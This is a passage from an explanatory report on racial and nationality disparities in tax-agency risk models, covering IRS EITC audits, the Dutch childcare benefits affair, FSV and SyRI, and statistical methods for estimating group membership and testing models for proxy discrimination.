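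GAO made six recommendations, and the IRS agreed to all of them. They included calculating the no-change rate without these cases, checking the birth and custody databases, and writing guidance on how to test the system for bias. In July 2026 GAO still listed all six as open, but the latest updates from the IRS dated from January 2025, so some of the work may be further along than the list shows.

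In September 2024 the Treasury's advisory subcommittee blamed the disparity on missing data, outdated models, underfunding and the rules on who can claim a child. It questioned the IRS's claim that dishonest tax preparers were part of the cause. By the IRS's figures, Black taxpayers made up 20% of all EITC claimants and 26% of those who used a high-risk preparer. The subcommittee recommended that the IRS apologise to Black taxpayers, collect data on race and regularly test its algorithms for bias.

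Those figures imply that Black claimants were about 1.4 times as likely as others to use such a preparer. Even if the IRS had audited only the clients of high-risk preparers, all at the same rate, Black claimants would have faced 1.4 times as many audits per person, not 2.9 or more. Preparers may explain a small part of the gap, but Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that differences in preparer use were a substantial cause.

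The biggest change was in the number of EITC audits. TIGTA found that the division responsible for most of them started 86,521 in fiscal year 2024, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

Fewer audits mean fewer frozen refunds, but they don't necessarily make the selection fairer. If the IRS had cut both groups' 2014 audit rates by 53%, the rates would have fallen to about 1.4% for Black claimants and 0.5% for others. The gap would have halved, but Black claimants would still have been audited at 2.9 times the rate of others.

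The new scoring model and the two trials could also change the ratio. One trial tests a machine learning model that would replace the Dependent Database's rules. The other, which began in August 2024, uses postal audits to check business expenses on returns that claim the EITC or other refundable credits. If the postal audits work, the IRS could pursue some business underreporting without paying for in-person audits. The IRS expected preliminary results in June 2025.

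TIGTA's May 2025 report criticised the IRS for setting no measurable goals for reducing the gap. The IRS had analysed audits under the new scoring model by race but considered it too early to report the findings. It said it would compare future results with the published disparities and agreed to check the demographics of its audits every year.

IRS officials also told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of an audit, regardless of demographics. The IRS could easily turn this into a measurable goal. Elzayn and colleagues have already compared audit rates this way for 2014, and the IRS did not meet the standard at any level of underreporting.

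### Fewer audits and fewer auditors in 2026

Auditing more business income takes experienced staff, and the IRS has lost many. The Tax Policy Center (2026) reports that Congress has taken back $53 billion of the nearly $80 billion in extra funding it gave the IRS in 2022, 78% of it from enforcement. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS had 17,517 employees in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal year 2024. Audits brought in $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2025, down from $10 billion.

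The IRS also opened over 120,000 fewer audits in 2025 than in the previous year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that new audits of individual returns fell by 30%.

The promised shift towards auditing rich taxpayers seems to have reversed. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports 2,264 audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more in fiscal year 2026, down from 6,786 the year before. IRS leaders say the agency will do fewer audits overall but target them better, with more use of AI. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fall mostly on the highest and lowest earners, and that middle earners are the least likely to be audited.

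The IRS may also be moving back towards postal audits, the kind that produced the racial gap. According to Taxgirl (2026), the extra tax that the IRS proposed after in-person audits fell from $24.1 billion in fiscal year 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount from postal audits rose in 2025. These figures measure tax rather than the number of people audited, so the IRS could have proposed more tax from the same number of postal audits.

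None of these figures gives audit rates by race, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed since 2014. The annual check that the IRS promised TIGTA could show this, if the IRS carries it out and publishes the results.

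## Nationality and risk scoring at the Dutch tax authority

The Dutch tax authority's data included nationality, whereas the IRS's data has no column for race. From 2013 the Dutch authority ran a model that gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The model scored claims for rent and childcare benefits, which the authority's benefits department, Toeslagen, paid in advance. It predicted incorrect claims rather than tax default, and the nearest tax equivalent of an incorrect claim is underreporting.

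The model became notorious through the childcare benefits affair, in which Toeslagen wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back money they had already spent on childcare. The model was self-learning, but it was a logistic regression, not a neural network.

### How Toeslagen built the model

In 2013 the Netherlands was in uproar over a gang that had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. On 25 April the tax authority's managers decided to speed up work on a risk model. They signed a contract with the consultancy Deloitte the next day, and staff developed and tested the model over the following long weekend. This timeline comes from the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), the record of a hearing in the Dutch lower house. The witness, a mathematician named Koemans, joined Deloitte's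 team in June 2013.

Koemans testified that the team chose logistic regression because staff could later find out why an application had scored high. Staff gave the software a few dozen features, such as income, rent, hours of childcare and the distance from home to nursery. Each month the software kept the 10 to 15 that best separated correct applications from incorrect ones. One feature was whether the rent was divisible by ten, probably because people who copy the figure from a contract usually enter an amount with cents.

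The labels came mostly from earlier checks. The finance ministry's *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (2021), a privacy assessment of the model, describes a spreadsheet of cases that staff had collected by hand since May 2013. Staff had not always recorded where a case came from, and the quality varied, but the spreadsheet supplied a substantial part of the training data. For other cases, a program compared the benefit before and after a check and used the difference to label the application correct or incorrect.

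That method could turn Toeslagen's own mistakes into labels. In a letter to parliament, Ministerie van Financiën (2021) admits that Toeslagen wrongly cut benefits when applicants didn't send documents, or when its own staff failed to record them properly. A parent's application could therefore be labelled incorrect because staff mishandled the documents. The IRS has a similar problem with taxpayers who don't answer its letters.

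Selective labels were a problem too. A member of the inquiry told Koemans that the training data contained more incorrect applications than correct ones, and that an earlier witness had said nobody used random samples. Koemans replied that the team had supplied lists for a random sample and received cases back. The ministry reports that staff assessed some randomly chosen applications over the years, so whether random samples were used may depend on the period.

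Koemans put the model's success rate at 90% to 95%, meaning the share of selected applications that Toeslagen's staff also considered high risk. This rate doesn't measure how many of those applications were wrong.

### Nationality and low income

The nationality feature had two values, Dutch and not Dutch. Someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as Dutch. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reproduces part of the scorecard for May 2018. Applicants got 8 points if they were Dutch or if their nationality was missing from the data, and −1 otherwise. More points evidently meant less risk, since the director of Toeslagen confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk score.

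The ministry says it included nationality because of the Bulgarian fraud and because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality, who sometimes struggled with the process. The second reason is plausible, because the rules are complicated even for people who read Dutch easily. But a high score delayed these applicants' money when they needed help with the form.

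Low income also raised the score. The Dutch magazine LINDA. reports that the ministry confirmed the model used a low-income feature several times from at least March 2016, and that a higher income lowered the risk score.

In April 2022 the ministry published *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compares the people the model selected with everyone who received the benefit. The figures are averages for 2015 to 2019:

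| | Childcare, selected | Childcare, everyone | Rent, selected | Rent, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Income (applicant's for childcare, household's for rent) | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% | – | – |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |

By these percentages, people without Dutch nationality were about six times as likely as Dutch people to be selected, for either benefit. From 2014 to 2019, officials checked about 79,000 people the model had selected, and about 20,000 of them did not have Dutch nationality.

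The last row of the table is an example of a proxy. Every resident has a citizen service number, and the model used the number's age to estimate how long a person had been in the country. Someone who arrived two years ago has a new number, whatever nationality is recorded for them. The government has since accepted that this feature also had a discriminatory effect.

Toeslagen removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019, because it no longer improved predictions much. The ministry's explanation is that the model's data by then included more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality, and that better help, including in other languages, may have reduced their errors. Alternatively, features such as the age of the number may already have carried the same information.

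Removing the column seems to have changed little. In one month of 2019, 21.2% of the 1,000 highest childcare scores belonged to people without Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the other scores. That is almost exactly the average for the whole period, most of which came before the removal. 30.8% of the top 1,000 lived in the four largest cities, compared with 12.5% of the rest, although the model had no feature for where people lived.

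The ministry argues that demography explains part of this pattern. People with low incomes receive the largest benefits, so they can face the largest repayments if something is wrong, and an early check can protect them. This is a fair reason to check large benefits more closely, but it explains the scores less well, because the model predicted whether an application was incorrect, not how much money was at stake. The ministry doesn't rule out bias. Its averages don't compare how often each group made mistakes, so they can't show how much of the gap came from real errors.

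### What a high score triggered

The model ran every month, just before Toeslagen paid the benefits, and gave each application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. Koemans told the Tweede Kamer that a score such as 0.49 showed only an application's place in the ranking. Toeslagen checked as many applications from the top of the ranking as its staff could handle, so a person's chance of a check depended partly on how many officials were available that month.

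Suppose a single mother started a new job and applied for childcare benefit. If her application landed near the top of the risk ranking, Toeslagen held back the payment, sometimes for months, while the nursery kept billing her. If she already had the benefit and asked for more because her hours had gone up, Toeslagen kept paying the old amount but delayed the increase.

An official then checked the application and asked for documents if something looked wrong. The official saw neither the score nor the reason for it. This may have prevented some prejudice, since a high score couldn't influence the official's judgement. But it also meant the official couldn't tell the mother why Toeslagen had picked her, even though Toeslagen had chosen a model whose scores could be explained.

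According to Koemans, the model couldn't distinguish honest mistakes from fraud, and everyone involved knew this. Toeslagen nevertheless passed the scores to a team that assessed signs of abuse, and that team could share them with fraud investigators. Toeslagen also used the scores to help choose addresses for joint inspections with other agencies and decide whether to investigate people whose names had come up in work on terrorist financing. The ministry later hired the accountancy firm PwC to find out where else the model had been used, as it told parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2023).

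### Harm from the model and harm from the law

A score could delay a payment, but the demands that put many families deep into debt came from how Toeslagen applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If a mother received €12,000 in benefit and couldn't prove she had paid the last €300 of her share, Toeslagen could demand the whole €12,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, supported this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

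Staff suspicions also caused harm independently of the risk model. A fraud team known as CAF investigated childcare organisations that it suspected of organised fraud, along with the parents who used them. These investigations started from a tip about an organisation and didn't need a risk score. Staff also searched by nationality without the model. In July 2013 Toeslagen ordered a monthly count of applicants by nationality to spot unusual activity, and in two CAF cases staff requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality.

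The compensation scheme covers benefit years going back to 2005, eight years before the model existed, so the model can't have caused the whole affair. It contributed mainly by selecting who was checked. Because a small mistake could cost an applicant a year's benefit, the over-selection of poor and foreign applicants was much more serious than it would have been under a proportionate law. The ministry counted about 26,000 checks of childcare applications selected by the model, but this figure doesn't show how many led to a wrongful demand.

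### What the regulator, Amnesty and parliament found

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found three violations. Toeslagen had kept data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants, used nationality in the risk model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The last two were also discriminatory. The right to childcare benefit depends partly on nationality, because foreign applicants must be in the country lawfully. But the model had no feature for lawful residence, and the authority concluded that Toeslagen could have used less intrusive data.

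In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that it had no data on second nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. The director of Toeslagen withdrew that statement in April 2019. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that the authority's systems still held the second nationality of 1.4 million people in 2018. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the three violations.

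Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (October 2021) argued that using nationality as a risk factor amounted to racial profiling, that a self-learning model could reinforce existing bias, and that officials had no way to see why somebody scored high. Amnesty called the system a black box, which describes how it appeared to officials and parents, although the weights of a logistic regression can be inspected.

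The first parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), concluded that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. College voor de Rechten van de Mens, the Dutch human rights institute, notes that an earlier advisory committee had found institutional bias. The second inquiry, which questioned Koemans, reported in 2024 and blamed the government, parliament and the courts. Neither inquiry treated the affair as mainly a software failure, which fits the evidence about the law and the fraud teams.

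### The FSV blacklist

The tax authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, called FSV (*Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, or fraud-signalling facility). It covered people who filed income tax returns or claimed benefits. Staff used it from November 2013 to February 2020 and recorded at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses in it.

Some entries on the list recorded proven fraud, but others recorded only a suspicion or a request for information from another public body. Nextens reports that the list included nationality and health data and was poorly secured.

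Staff in different parts of the tax authority consulted FSV when assessing tax returns and benefit applications, and when deciding whether to fine people over unpaid debts. They also shared its contents outside the system and consulted it when designing risk models, so an unconfirmed suspicion about one taxpayer could affect how the authority selected others.

Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reports that the data protection authority found no legal basis for the list. Some entries were wrong or out of date, and staff kept them far too long. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said more than a quarter of a million people had been on it, often wrongly.

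In April 2022 the regulator fined the finance minister another €3.7 million, its largest fine at the time. The regulator cited the tax authority's own research, which showed that staff had instructions to judge the risk of fraud partly by people's nationality and appearance. Removing proxies from a model would not have prevented this direct discrimination by people. The fines are a weak deterrent, since one part of the state pays them to another.

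### SyRI and the 2020 judgment

The joint inspections that used Toeslagen's scores were part of a programme of cooperation between agencies. The programme also handled requests to use SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), a separate system for finding tax, benefit and labour fraud. Parliament gave SyRI a legal basis in 2014. Municipalities, the tax authority and other agencies could ask the social affairs ministry to link their data on a particular area, including taxes, benefits, work, housing, debts and education.

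In SyRI, an intermediary replaced names with codes, joined the files and compared them with a risk model. If a person's data matched the model, the intermediary restored their identity and analysts at the ministry looked at the case again. The analysts could then send the agencies a risk report, which could lead to an investigation. People whose data went through SyRI generally received no notice.

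Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology to do it. But it held that the intrusion must be proportionate to the aim, and that the law needs safeguards that let people check whether it is.

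SyRI failed in court because the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret. Residents couldn't find out how the system had assessed them or defend themselves against a report. The state told the court that SyRI did not use deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks), but the court could not verify this.

The secrecy also made it impossible to check for discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and the court saw a risk that it would link poverty or an immigrant background to fraud without anybody noticing. More checks in those neighbourhoods would also find more fraud there, which could confirm their bad reputation. The court ruled that the law offered too little protection against discrimination, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The government did not appeal.

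### Reforms and later supervision

Toeslagen stopped using its risk model in November 2019 because it needed the staff for complaints and appeals. It abandoned the model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with European data protection law. The privacy assessment should have come before the model but was not finished until March 2021.

In September 2021 Toeslagen began testing a replacement on 500 applications for rent benefit. It uses fixed rules instead of learned weights. For instance, it can select an application if the rent changes three times in quick succession, which may mean the applicant doesn't know what figure to enter. The official knows the reason for the selection and tells the applicant. Toeslagen also decided not to reuse the old training cases.

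Fixed rules are easier to explain, but they can select the wrong people. Koemans recalled that before 2013, staff checked parents whose child was registered at another address, until they found that many of these parents were separated and shared custody. Toeslagen wanted a model that weighed many features together, partly to avoid such mistakes. The model didn't remove this one entirely. In the ministry's *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the child lived elsewhere in 9% of the selected childcare cases, compared with 1% of all cases.

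The government also set up an inspectorate for tax, benefits and customs, and planned an independent council to advise the finance ministry on algorithms. The ministry's lessons from the model include keeping proper records, using random samples or control groups, and having the people who build a model talk regularly to the officials who handle its cases.

The data protection authority is still not satisfied that the tax authority has everything in order. In March 2025, it advised the tax authority to check whether its register of data breaches was complete and to involve its privacy officer through a fixed, documented procedure (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The tax authority had neglected basic administration of this kind with FSV.

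On 8 August 2025 the regulator asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against the European rules on automated decisions, among other requirements. Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), a note to the state secretary for taxation, also treats the request as a matter of preventing discrimination. Five years after Toeslagen abandoned its model, the regulator still wanted the tax authority to test the tools it uses on taxpayers, though the request does not establish that any of them discriminates.

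The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has kept the tax authority under intensified supervision. As part of this, it reassessed the authority's privacy organisation and wrote to the state secretary about it on 24 March 2026 (*Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

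## Testing a model for proxy effects and correcting it

To test a model for discrimination, a tax agency needs to know which group each taxpayer belongs to. The Dutch authority could look up nationality, but Elzayn and colleagues had to rely on estimates of race for taxpayers in the United States.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

They used Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which estimates the probability that a person is Black from their surname, first name and census block group, an area of about 600 to 3,000 people:

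*b* = *s* *f*<sub>1</sub> *g*<sub>1</sub> / [*s* *f*<sub>1</sub> *g*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *s*) *f*<sub>0</sub> *g*<sub>0</sub>]

Here *s* is the share of people with the surname who are Black, *f*<sub>1</sub> is the share of Black people who have the first name, and *g*<sub>1</sub> is the share of Black people who live in the block group. The same shares among everyone else are *f*<sub>0</sub> and *g*<sub>0</sub>.

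Suppose 40% of people with a taxpayer's surname are Black. Suppose also that 0.3% of Black people and 0.2% of others have his first name, and that 0.002% of Black people and 0.0005% of others live in his block group.

- Black: 0.4 × 0.003 × 0.00002 = 0.000000024
- Not Black: 0.6 × 0.002 × 0.000005 = 0.000000006

The first number is four times the second, so the probability that he is Black is 80%.

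The multiplication requires the three clues to be independent among people of the same race, but they probably aren't, for instance because relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The first-name data come from mortgage applications and cover only the 4,250 most common names, and all three clues were available for just 73% of returns.

To test the estimates, the researchers matched about 2.5 million tax records to North Carolina voter registrations, which include race. About 90% of the time, BIFSG gave a randomly chosen Black taxpayer a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen non-Black taxpayer.

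### Why a cut-off can mislead

The obvious next step is to label everyone above some probability as Black and compare audit rates. In the North Carolina records, every cut-off made many mistakes:

| Cut-off | Share of Black taxpayers labelled Black | Share of those labelled Black who are Black |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 65% |
| 75% | 47% | 77% |
| 90% | 29% | 86% |

A high cut-off also selects unusual people, because BIFSG gives a probability near 100% only to someone with a distinctively Black name in a mostly Black neighbourhood. The IRS may audit such people more or less often than other Black taxpayers. Here is an invented example with 5,000 taxpayers:

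| Estimated probability of being Black | Taxpayers | Audits of Black taxpayers | Audits of others | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 36 of 900 | 3 of 100 | 39 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 15 of 500 | 10 of 500 | 25 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 6 of 300 | 27 of 2,700 | 33 |

The true audit rates are 3.35% for Black taxpayers (57 of 1,700) and 1.21% for others (40 of 3,300), a gap of 2.14 percentage points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race sees only the first two columns and the last one. The auditor would calculate a gap of 2.45 points with a cut-off of 75% and 2.10 points with a cut-off of 40%.

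Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, cite earlier studies of mortgage data with the same problem. Cut-offs tended to exaggerate the real gap, and the result depended heavily on the cut-off chosen. An American regulator also used a version of the method, based on surnames and addresses, in a case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, which the bank settled for $98 million.

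### Two estimates that bracket the gap

Elzayn and colleagues avoid cut-offs by using the probabilities themselves. Their probabilistic estimator counts a taxpayer with an 80% probability as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of another taxpayer:

*D*<sub>p</sub> = Σ *b*<sub>*i*</sub>*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> − Σ (1 − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ (1 − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)

*Y* is 1 if the IRS audited the person and 0 if it didn't. The linear estimator instead fits a straight line through audits and probabilities, and takes its slope as the gap between a probability of 0 and a probability of 1:

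*D*<sub>l</sub> = Σ (*Y*<sub>*i*</sub> − *Ȳ*)(*b*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b̄*) / Σ (*b*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b̄*)²

In the invented example, the probabilistic estimate is 1.60 points and the linear one is 3.50, on either side of the true 2.14. This isn't luck. If the probabilities are accurate, meaning that 80% of the people with a probability of 80% really are Black, then in a large enough sample:

*D*<sub>p</sub> = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

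*D*<sub>l</sub> = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

*D* is the true gap and *B* is 1 for Black taxpayers. The first covariance is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with a higher estimated probability more often. When both are positive, the probabilistic estimate is too low and the linear one is too high, so *D* lies between them. When both are negative, the probabilistic estimate is too high and the linear one is too low. If the signs differ, both estimates can be wrong in the same direction.

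There are reasons to expect both to be positive. Names and addresses don't fully capture differences in marriage rates, which affect who can claim a child and so who gets audited. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctive names have lower incomes, and the IRS audits some low-income groups more often.

The North Carolina records allowed a direct check, which showed that both covariances were clearly positive among all taxpayers and among EITC claimants. For all taxpayers, the gap by self-reported race was 0.8 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted the probabilities to fit the state's voters, the two estimators gave 0.5 and 1.1. Among EITC claimants, the gap was 1.8 points and the estimates were 1.2 and 2.6.

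Among people who didn't claim the credit, the second covariance was about zero, so the upper figure of 0.18 points for this group is not a reliable maximum. The self-reported gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than that. The check also covers only registered voters, which leaves out non-citizens. But voter files from six other southern states gave similar results, so the range for taxpayers as a whole looks sound.

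A weaker proxy gives a wider range. Using only addresses, the researchers put the national gap between 0.70 and 1.74 points. Adding names narrowed the range to 0.81 to 1.34 points.

### Bounds without assumptions

Kallus and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about those covariances, an auditor can't determine the exact gap even with unlimited data, unless the clues perfectly predict either race or the decision. The auditor can only calculate the range of gaps that fit the data.

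Suppose a share *p* of the people with a particular set of clues are Black, and the agency audited a share *q* of them. The share who are both Black and audited must then satisfy:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ share Black and audited ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

In the invented example, this rules out almost nothing. Audits are so rare that either group could contain all 97 of them, so the gap could be anywhere from −2.9 percentage points, if no Black taxpayers were audited, to +5.7, if only Black taxpayers were. Elzayn and colleagues report the same problem with the real tax data, where these bounds can't show which group the IRS audits more.

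The bounds are more useful when decisions are less lopsided or the proxies are stronger. Kallus and colleagues tested them on 14,903 mortgage applications in which people had stated their race. With county and income as proxies, the bounds contained the true gap in approval rates but were wide enough to include zero. In a second test, on doses of the drug warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the bounds were narrow.

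The narrower range is useful for tax audits, as long as someone has checked the two covariances against self-reported race. Without such records, an agency can't tell whether the true value lies between its two estimates.

### What to compare between groups

Once an auditor can estimate group membership, the simplest test is to compare flag rates, the share of each group that the model flags. For each group, the auditor can then calculate the share of compliant taxpayers who are flagged (the false positive rate), the share of defaulters who are flagged (recall) and the share of flagged taxpayers who are in default (precision). The auditor can also check whether the scores are calibrated in every group, so that, for example, about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% are in default.

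A model can't equalise all of these if one group defaults more often. Suppose 10% of a majority and 20% of a minority underreport, with 1,000 people in each group. One model has the same error rates in both groups. A second model is calibrated, gives everyone a score of either 5% or 55%, and flags those who score 55%.

| | Majority, equal errors | Minority, equal errors | Majority, calibrated | Minority, calibrated |
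|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 15% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 5% | 16.9% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Precision | 40% | 60% | 55% | 55% |

In each group, 55% of the people the calibrated model flags are defaulters, but a compliant member of the minority is more than three times as likely to be flagged as a compliant member of the majority.

No amount of better programming would remove the conflict. If *d* is a group's default rate, *r* its recall and *f* its false positive rate, the earlier formula for precision becomes:

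precision / (1 − precision) = (*r* / *f*) × *d* / (1 − *d*)

If two groups have the same *r* and *f* but different default rates *d*, their precision differs unless the model never flags a compliant person or never catches a defaulter. Their flag rates, *rd* + *f*(1 − *d*), also differ unless the model flags defaulters and compliant people at the same rate.

An agency therefore has to choose among these measures. For audits and frozen refunds, the false positive rate seems the most important, because it measures the burden on people who did nothing wrong. It is also hard to measure, because the agency needs random audits to learn how many unflagged people are compliant. The agency can calculate flag rates without any audit results, so it has little excuse not to.

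Kallus and colleagues note the criticism that flag rates and error rates both average over people far from the cut-off. Two groups can face the same cut-off and still have different rates because one has more people well above it. A gap in these measures is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the model treats similar people differently.

Elzayn and colleagues give a formula for looking further. It splits a gap in flag rates into the parts that come from errors and from real differences:

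gap = (1 − *c*<sub>0</sub>)(*f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>0</sub>) + *c*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) + (*c*<sub>1</sub> − *c*<sub>0</sub>)(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>1</sub>)

The 1 stands for the minority and the 0 for the majority, *c* is the share a perfect model would flag, and *m* is the share of those people the real model misses. The calibrated model has a 20-point gap, of which 10.7 points come from the minority's higher false positive rate and only 6.6 from the real difference in default.

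In the IRS simulations, the model that predicted overclaimed credits was more likely to wrongly select Black claimants than other claimants, and less likely to miss them when they had overclaimed. The IRS's own measure of whether someone had wrongly claimed a child had the same pattern. Both differences raise the audit rate for Black claimants.

### Looking for proxies inside a network

A gap between groups doesn't show which features cause it, so one way to start is to train a second model to predict the protected characteristic from the tax model's features. If it does no better than chance, the features contain little information about the group that such a model can find. In the town divided into North and South, predicting the group from whether someone lives in North gives an area under the curve of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. BIFSG, which predicts race from names and addresses, reaches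 0.90.

This test shows only which information the network could use. To get closer to what it does use, an auditor can run the test on the hidden layer by recording the output of every hidden unit for each taxpayer, then training a simple model to predict the group from those outputs. If that model predicts the group well, the network has kept information about the group while discarding much else.

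A hidden unit that predicts ethnic origin may still not affect the score, so the auditor should also change the unit's output and check how the score changes. The café's network has two hidden units, with outputs of 0.762 and 0.197, and gives a score of 46%. Suppose the second unit predicts ethnic origin and its average output is zero. Replacing its output for the café with that average lowers the score to 41%. If doing this for everybody lowers scores much more in one group than in the other, the unit is contributing to the gap. It could still be measuring something legitimate that differs between the groups, such as line of business.

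Removing a feature and retraining the network is a more direct test, because it shows what results the agency would get without that feature. Blanking out the postcode in a finished network doesn't show what a new network would learn to use instead. Removing features one at a time can still miss a proxy. If the data contain both the postcode and the distance to the nearest tax office, removing either one changes little, so the auditor has to remove them together.

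Explanation scores are tempting because they give a number for each feature and each taxpayer. One popular method, SHAP, takes the difference between a taxpayer's score and the average score and divides it among the features. Vamossy used it on neural networks that predict consumer default. Such numbers can mislead in several ways:

- They depend on the comparison. In the café's network, filing 32 days late gives a score of 41%, compared with 29% for 8 days and 46% for 20 days. So lateness adds 12 points or takes away 5, depending on which café you compare it with.
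- They can split the credit between similar features, so that a strong proxy appears as five weak ones.
- Some methods feed the network made-up taxpayers, such as a 19-year-old with a pension. Someone who wanted to hide a proxy could build a model that recognises such unlikely people and behaves well only on them.

More fundamentally, an explanation score can't distinguish the two towns with nearly the same flags, because in both the explanation for flagging someone in North is that they live there. The auditor still has to add the group column to tell the towns apart.

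### Using fewer or coarser features

If the tests find a problem, the agency should first check what its model is trained to predict, since changing that target reversed the racial gap in the IRS simulations. The other corrections keep the target and change the model or how the agency uses its scores.

The simplest correction is to leave features out, but deleting the obvious ones isn't enough. The simulated IRS model that predicted overclaimed credits had no data on race, gender, age or location, and it still selected Black claimants much more often than others.

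Elzayn and colleagues then looked at the model's 20 most important features and found six whose values differed markedly by race. When they retrained the model without those six, it performed about as well at the real audit rate, with a substantially smaller racial gap. This can happen because an agency needs to rank only the top 1% or 2% of returns correctly, and a feature may improve predictions for the other returns but contribute little to ranking those at the top.

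This is the most encouraging result for any correction on tax data, but it comes from a simulation, and the researchers warn that the IRS might not get the same result by dropping the same six features. Using fewer variables also doesn't necessarily make the list fair. Norway cut its list from 500 variables to 30 but kept age.

Coarser geography is a milder version of the same correction. The agency replaces the neighbourhood with the town or region, so the model can't tell North from South. Suppose it has to choose 3,000 of the 10,000 taxpayers:

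| | Defaulters found by flagging North | Defaulters found without knowing the area | Minority flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town (area matters) | 360 | 234 | 75% and 30% |
| Second town (only the group matters) | 270 | 216 | 75% and 30% |

The gap between the groups disappears in both towns, but the agency misses 35% of the defaulters it would otherwise have found in the first town, compared with 20% in the second. In practice the model would have other features, so the loss would be smaller. The gap would also shrink less, because those features could still reveal the group.

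Regions also carry information about race. Kallus and colleagues found that an applicant's county, which can have hundreds of thousands of residents, predicted race better than income did. An agency that switches to larger areas should therefore repeat its tests for proxy effects.

### Removing the part that predicts the group

An agency can also keep a feature but subtract each group's average from it. If disabled people file 10 days late on average and other people file 6 days late, the agency subtracts 10 from each disabled person's figure and 6 from everyone else's. A disabled person who files 12 days late then has a value of 2, while a non-disabled person who files 12 days late has a value of 6.

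This equalises only the averages. If lateness varies more among disabled people, a neural network can still learn that very high and very low values are signs of disability. The agency also has to know who is disabled each time it scores a return.

A variant needs group data only for training. The programmers include the group column when they train the model, then set it to the same value for everyone when they score returns. The column absorbs the effect of group membership, so the other features keep only the effect they have on their own. In the third town, where area and group both matter, this reduces the score difference between North and South from 4.3 points to 3.0.

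North still has the higher score, though, so an agency that flags the 3,000 highest scores would flag the same people as before. With more features in the model, the smaller difference would let other facts outweigh area for some taxpayers. An agency has to measure on its own data whether this happens often enough to matter.

### Fairness constraints in training

Programmers can also make unfairness part of the error that training reduces:

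total loss = *L* + *k* × (gap between groups)²

*L* is the usual loss and *k* sets how much weight the agency gives to the gap. The gap could be the difference between the groups' average scores among compliant taxpayers. If those averages are 30% and 20% and *k* is 10, the penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so training will make predictions slightly worse if that shrinks the gap enough.

Vamossy trained neural networks for consumer credit under similar constraints, one defined by age and another by a proxy for race. On tax data, the clearest measurement is for income groups rather than race. It is discouraging, because the constraint that Black and colleagues put on their random forest reduced the tax it found by more than three quarters.

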